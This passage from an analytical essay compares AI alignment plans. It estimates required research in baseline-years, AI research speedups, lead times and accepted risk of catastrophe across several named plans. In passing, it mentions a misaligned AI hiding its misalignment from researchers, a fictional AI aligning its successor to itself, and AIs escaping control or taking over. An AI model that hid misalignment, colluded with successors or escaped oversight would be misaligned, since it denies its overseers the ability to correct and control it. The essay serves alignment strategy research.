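If the essay's guess about the amount of work required is right, six months is enough at a 100x speedup but far too short at 10x. These conversions assume that every person-year is equally useful, which probably underestimates the work, since researchers tend to solve the easier problems first.

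The table has no row for P versus NP because an estimate of its person-years would not be informative. People who put alignment at this level of difficulty tend to think that most existing research won't help with superintelligence, and that a solution depends on abstract work that few people do or can do. The essay's author finds this a little implausible, because safety in most fields comes from adding precautions one at a time, checking for ways they might fail, and fixing the flaws.

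The author also questions whether people would need to outwit a superintelligence to control its motives, and offers a personal example. The author understands how evolution produced human drives and could perhaps have resisted some of them, but chose not to. This suggests that a mind can see where its motives came from and still keep them, though it doesn't help much with the earlier problem of giving an AI the right motives.

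Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, is more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he argues that current models are fairly well aligned, but that the hard parts, such as supervising systems smarter than their supervisors, mostly lie ahead. He describes the problems that remain but doesn't estimate how many years they will take, so there is no figure to convert. But if he is right, success with today's models is poor evidence that the field has done 10 to 20% of the work.

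The essay doesn't argue for relying on a short lead either. Its author doesn't trust AIs to align themselves unsupervised, and wants to more than double the field's growth rate and buy more time. Without AI help, the field would finish 20 to 45 baseline-years of work in about 7 to 10 years if it kept growing by 25% a year, or in 5 to 7 years if it grew by 50% a year.

### Difficulty, goal and accepted risk

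People who agree about how hard alignment is may still disagree about how much work is required, because that also depends on the goal and how much risk they accept.

The time needed after the handoff can depend heavily on the goal. Redwood Research thought that having a little of the lead left, such as one month, would probably be enough for trusted AIs to continue safely. The writer of another exit plan would aim for more than three years between having such AIs and needing to build substantially superhuman ones to keep up with competitors. At a steady 100x speedup, one month yields about 8 years of research at the baseline pace, and three years yields 300.

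The accepted risk can change the figure about as much. With the logarithmic spread used earlier, in which alignment takes somewhere from *x* to *y* baseline-years, the work needed to bring the chance of failure down to *r* is

required work = *x* × (*y*/*x*)^(1 − *r*)

With *x* at 1 and *y* at 1,000, this gives:

| Chance of failure accepted | Required work, in baseline-years | Speedup needed over six months | Speedup needed over ten years |
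|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45 | 89x | 4.5x |
| 15% | 355 | 710x | 35x |
| 1% | 933 | 1,870x | 93x |

All three rows describe the same problem and the same uncertainty about it, but someone who accepts at most a 1% risk needs 21 times as much work as someone who accepts 45%. That difference is not much smaller than the 33-fold difference between speedups of 3x and 100x.

People do differ this much about risk, and sometimes change their minds. One writer later called their own plan for handling early powerful AI objectively unacceptable. They had lost sight of how terrible a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover is, partly because earlier estimates of the danger had been so much higher. The draft treaty to postpone superintelligence presents a halt as the only acceptable way to deal with the risk of misalignment and takeover. It states that the difficulty of alignment is not its main subject, and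 gives only some general reasons to expect alignment to be hard.

A planner may also forecast more risk than they would choose. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. If waiting another ten years would cut the risk to 1%, he might well choose to wait.

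### What a verdict leaves open

When someone says six months is enough, we learn only that the required work divided by the speedup is at most six months. Two people can agree on this even if their estimates of both the work and the speedup differ by a factor of ten.

| | First author | Second author |
|---|---|---|
| Required work | 5 baseline-years | 50 baseline-years |
| Expected speedup | 10x | 100x |
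| Time needed | 6 months | 6 months |
| Time needed if the speedup is only 2x | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| Time saved by doing 2 baseline-years in advance | 10 weeks | 1 week |

They would give a company the same answer about its lead, but very different advice about almost everything else. The first should care a lot about preparation and could survive a disappointing speedup with a short agreement between governments. The second's plan fails completely if AI turns out to be a mediocre researcher.

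We can't recover the two numbers from longer statements either, unless the author gives at least one of them. Kokotajlo says that if only humans did the research, a decade probably wouldn't be enough. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs, each as capable as a human researcher but thinking 100 times as fast, could finish in a few years. If "a few" means three, at least three readings fit what he says.

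| What sets the pace | Speedup | Required work, in baseline-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that AI can hardly shorten, such as human checking | 4x | 12 |
| How fast the AIs think | 100x | 300 |
| The square root of the total labour, compared with 1,000 people | 10,000x | 30,000 |

All three take three years and would take unaided humans more than ten. In the first, alignment takes about as much work as steam engine safety did, and in the last it takes much more than Apollo did.

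### The plans side by side

The table lists each author's assumptions. Entries marked "inferred" follow from other things the authors wrote or from calculations earlier in this reference. The other figures are the authors' own.

| Plan | Lead or time | Speedup or labour | Goal | Risk accepted | Required work, in baseline-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's coalition | X months, with no figure for X | 15,000 researchers working 15 months per month of lead; 15x to 690x (inferred) | Align systems too dangerous to build without more research | Missing | Missing |
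| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2 months | 20x to 40x (inferred) | An aligned AI that can align its successors | Missing | 5 to 10 (inferred) |
| Greenblatt's Plan C | 2 to 9 months | 3x to 5x (inferred from the alignment roadmap) | A rapid handoff | Missing; higher than in Plan A (inferred) | Missing |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | 1 to 3 years | Missing | Missing | Missing; between Plans A and C (inferred) | Missing |
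| Greenblatt's Plan A | 10 years | Missing | Get through a slow, controlled takeoff safely | 7%, later about 19% | Missing |
| *AI 2040* | About 10 years, of which 5 with expert-level AIs (inferred) | Tens of billions of researcher-years | AIs that people are very certain are aligned, then superintelligence | About 15% | More than 10 (inferred) |
| Soares | None | More than 40 people add nothing in his toy model | Aligned superintelligence (inferred) | Missing | 25, in sequence (inferred from the toy model) |

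The risks in the table are forecasts of what would happen under each plan, because none of these authors names a risk above which the leader should refuse to continue. Nobody states how many years the whole field would need to do the required work. The figure for *AI 2027* comes from a remark that hundreds of researchers would need many years, and Soares chose his numbers to illustrate a point.

### Swapping the numbers

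To see whether the speedup or the required work matters more, we can apply the same three speedups to every row, then swap the required work between plans with modest goals and plans with ambitious ones. To fill in the missing numbers, we assume a six-month lead for both Finnveden's coalition and Soares. We also assume that a handoff takes 5 baseline-years, as in the earlier example, and that an aligned superintelligence takes the 20 to 45 baseline-years calculated from the 2026 essay.

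"Borderline" means the answer depends on where the lead or the work falls in its range. An arrow shows where the exchange changed the verdict.

| Plan and time | Required work before → after | 3x | 10x | 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, 6 months | 20–45 → 5–10 | no | no → borderline | yes |
| *AI 2027*, 2 months | 5–10 → 20–45 | no | no | yes → no |
| Plan C, 2 to 9 months | 5 → 20–45 | no | borderline → no | yes → borderline |
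| Plan B, 1 to 3 years | 20–45 → 5 | no → borderline | borderline → yes | yes |
| Plan A, 10 years | 20–45 → 5 | borderline → yes | yes | yes |
| *AI 2040*, 5 years | 20–45 → 5 | no → yes | yes | yes |
| Soares, 6 months | 25 in sequence → 5 that people can divide | no | no → yes | no → yes |

On these figures, the speedup matters more than the amount of work required. Raising the speedup from 3x to 100x changes the verdict from no to yes in five of the seven rows. Changing the amount of work required fully reverses the verdict in only four cases, two at 100x, one at 10x and one at 3x.

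That result depends on how far we let each number vary. The speedups vary 33-fold, while the required work varies only 9-fold, from 5 to 45 baseline-years. If we use Apollo's 1,600 to 1,800 baseline-years instead, every plan fails at every speedup, including ten years at 100x. The required work varies about 700-fold from the easiest version of steam engine safety to Apollo. If that whole range is plausible, uncertainty about the required work matters more than uncertainty about the speedup.

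Soares's 25 baseline-years is about as much work as the essay's 20 to 45, but at a 100x speedup Finnveden's coalition succeeds and Soares's field doesn't. His row differs from the rest because the table assumes that AI adds researchers without shortening his long strands of work. If AIs could think through those strands 100 times as fast as people, they would finish in three months.

### Do the authors disagree about the work?

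The swap test shows which changes could reverse a verdict, but to find out what divides the authors, we have to look at what they believe. The most useful evidence of this is that some of them wrote more than one of these plans.

The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Thomas Larsen and Greenblatt among the scenario's six authors. They also wrote the alignment roadmap for a company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, which one of the AI Futures Project's authors confirms assumes much less time than Plan A. The two documents differ in how much governments are willing to do, which changes the goal and the risk. Larsen and Greenblatt presumably held the same views on the speedup and the difficulty of alignment in both. The company in the roadmap hands off while the danger is still high because its rivals are close behind, whereas the countries in *AI 2040* can wait until they are satisfied.

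This is fairly strong evidence that the plans differ more in their goals and the risk they accept than in the speedup they assume, at least when the same people wrote them. It doesn't support the idea that people who write long plans think alignment is a bigger problem.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, OpenBrain gets an aligned AI in three months. He and his colleagues called the ending's technical assumptions optimistic when they published it, so the three months isn't an estimate of how much work they expected. In 2026 Kokotajlo dismissed the idea of solving alignment in three months, remarking that "most things take more than three months", and thought that even a year probably wouldn't be enough.

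A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* took another reader to be suggesting that technical alignment would take three years rather than 14, and cited Agent-4's work on its successor in support. The commenter lost sight of the goal, because Agent-4 only needed its successor to be loyal to Agent-4. It didn't have to work out how humans can check a mind smarter than their own.

### The immense workforce in AI 2040

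A huge workforce is not the same as a huge speedup, so *AI 2040* does not offer simpler evidence that required work is what matters, even though the billions of AI researchers in *Introducing Plan A* still need years.

Kokotajlo wants years mostly because of delays that extra researchers can't remove. He expects developers to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps start training runs again with a different architecture. Four halts of six months each would take two years even if AIs did all the research in between instantly.

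He also worries that a misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it is too late, so researchers wouldn't get the quick feedback that lets them correct ordinary mistakes. Some safety measures may also slow down training, for example by requiring extra computing power that makes the training run longer. These delays belong to the fixed share, and they lower the speedup rather than add to the work.

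At the 3x to 5x speedup for safety research forecast in the alignment roadmap, ten years would yield 30 to 50 baseline-years, close to the 20 to 45 we calculated from the 2026 essay. The authors could therefore want a decade while thinking that alignment is a job of ordinary size. Their published statements are also consistent with thinking that it is enormous and that the billions of later AIs will be far more productive.

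### The dispute with people who want a shutdown

The speedup matters more in the argument between supporters of Plan A and people who want to shut down AI development for decades. Supporters of a shutdown don't trust AIs to do the hard parts of the research, so they could accept the essay's estimate of 20 to 45 baseline-years of work and still ask for 20 to 45 calendar years.

Many of them also think alignment is harder. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the AI Futures Project's launch post, a critic who wanted time to make people more intelligent guessed that this was the underlying disagreement. Another commenter gave a 98% chance of extinction, or of people losing any real control over the future, if the major laboratories kept advancing much as they had. He hoped the delay would leave time for some miracle whose nature he couldn't guess, rather than for AIs to do research. A larger speedup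 wouldn't change his mind, because he doesn't think the research AI can do is the right research.

One participant in the debate tried to list the main points of disagreement. They include how bad a Chinese superintelligence would be, whether an agreement could last 30 years, whether people can get useful work out of AIs that are much more powerful than today's but not superhuman, and how doomed current alignment plans are. The last two concern the speedup and the difficulty of alignment. But a defender of Plan A replied that the main point for him was the agreement. He said that he and his colleagues had played through this kind of arrangement in several wargames, and it had often broken down.

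He also thought that people could plausibly get very valuable work from AIs they controlled but didn't fully trust, though he wasn't confident. If the AIs weren't useful, he would fall back on a longer pause and try to make people more intelligent, much as his opponents propose. So the dispute is partly about what to try first. A supporter of Plan A can start by using AI and switch to the longer pause if the speedup is disappointing, as long as the more powerful AIs built in the meantime haven't escaped control and the agreement still holds.

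The hypothesis that required work and accepted risk explain why the plans differ is therefore only partly right. As far as we can tell from people who have planned for both, accepted risk and the goal explain most of the difference between a company's nine months and a decade under an agreement. For plans that take several decades, the usable speedup probably matters as much as the amount of work. It is hard to tell which of these two people are arguing about. For example, "Alignment will take 25 years" sounds like a claim about the amount of work, but Soares's argument depends on extra help being unable to speed up part of it.

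### The survey about lead time

The defender of Plan A in that debate proposed a way to settle part of it. He thought the key question was how much the chance of aligning AI rises with each year of lead that a developer spends on safety. He and his colleagues were trying to survey the thinkers whose judgement on this they most respected. He expected the chance to be substantially higher with years or decades of lead than with none, and he thought that rejecting Plan A would require being very sure that current alignment plans are doomed.

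He was almost certainly Thomas Larsen. Another participant refers to the two defenders of Plan A as Ryan and Thomas, and Ryan Greenblatt appears separately in the discussion. As of October 2026, Larsen and his colleagues don't seem to have published any results.

Such a curve would be valuable to a government deciding whether to negotiate for five more years, but it wouldn't tell us why the respondents disagreed. In the logarithmic model, the chance of success with a speedup *m* and a lead *L* is

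log(*mL*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

If we multiply the speedup *m* and both ends of the range of work required, *x* and *y*, by ten, the chance that a given lead is enough stays the same. For example, a six-month lead has a 23% chance of being enough if we assume a 10x speedup and 1 to 1,000 baseline-years of alignment work, and the same chance if we assume 100x and 10 to 10,000 baseline-years.

The survey could distinguish the two people by also asking how the chance would rise with no help from AI. The first would need five years to reach 23%, and the second would need 50. The survey would also have to specify whether "success" means a reasonable handoff or an aligned superintelligence, since respondents might otherwise draw different curves only because they read the word differently. Because supporters of Plan A are choosing whom to ask, the sample may leave out some of the people who most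 disagree with them about the answer.
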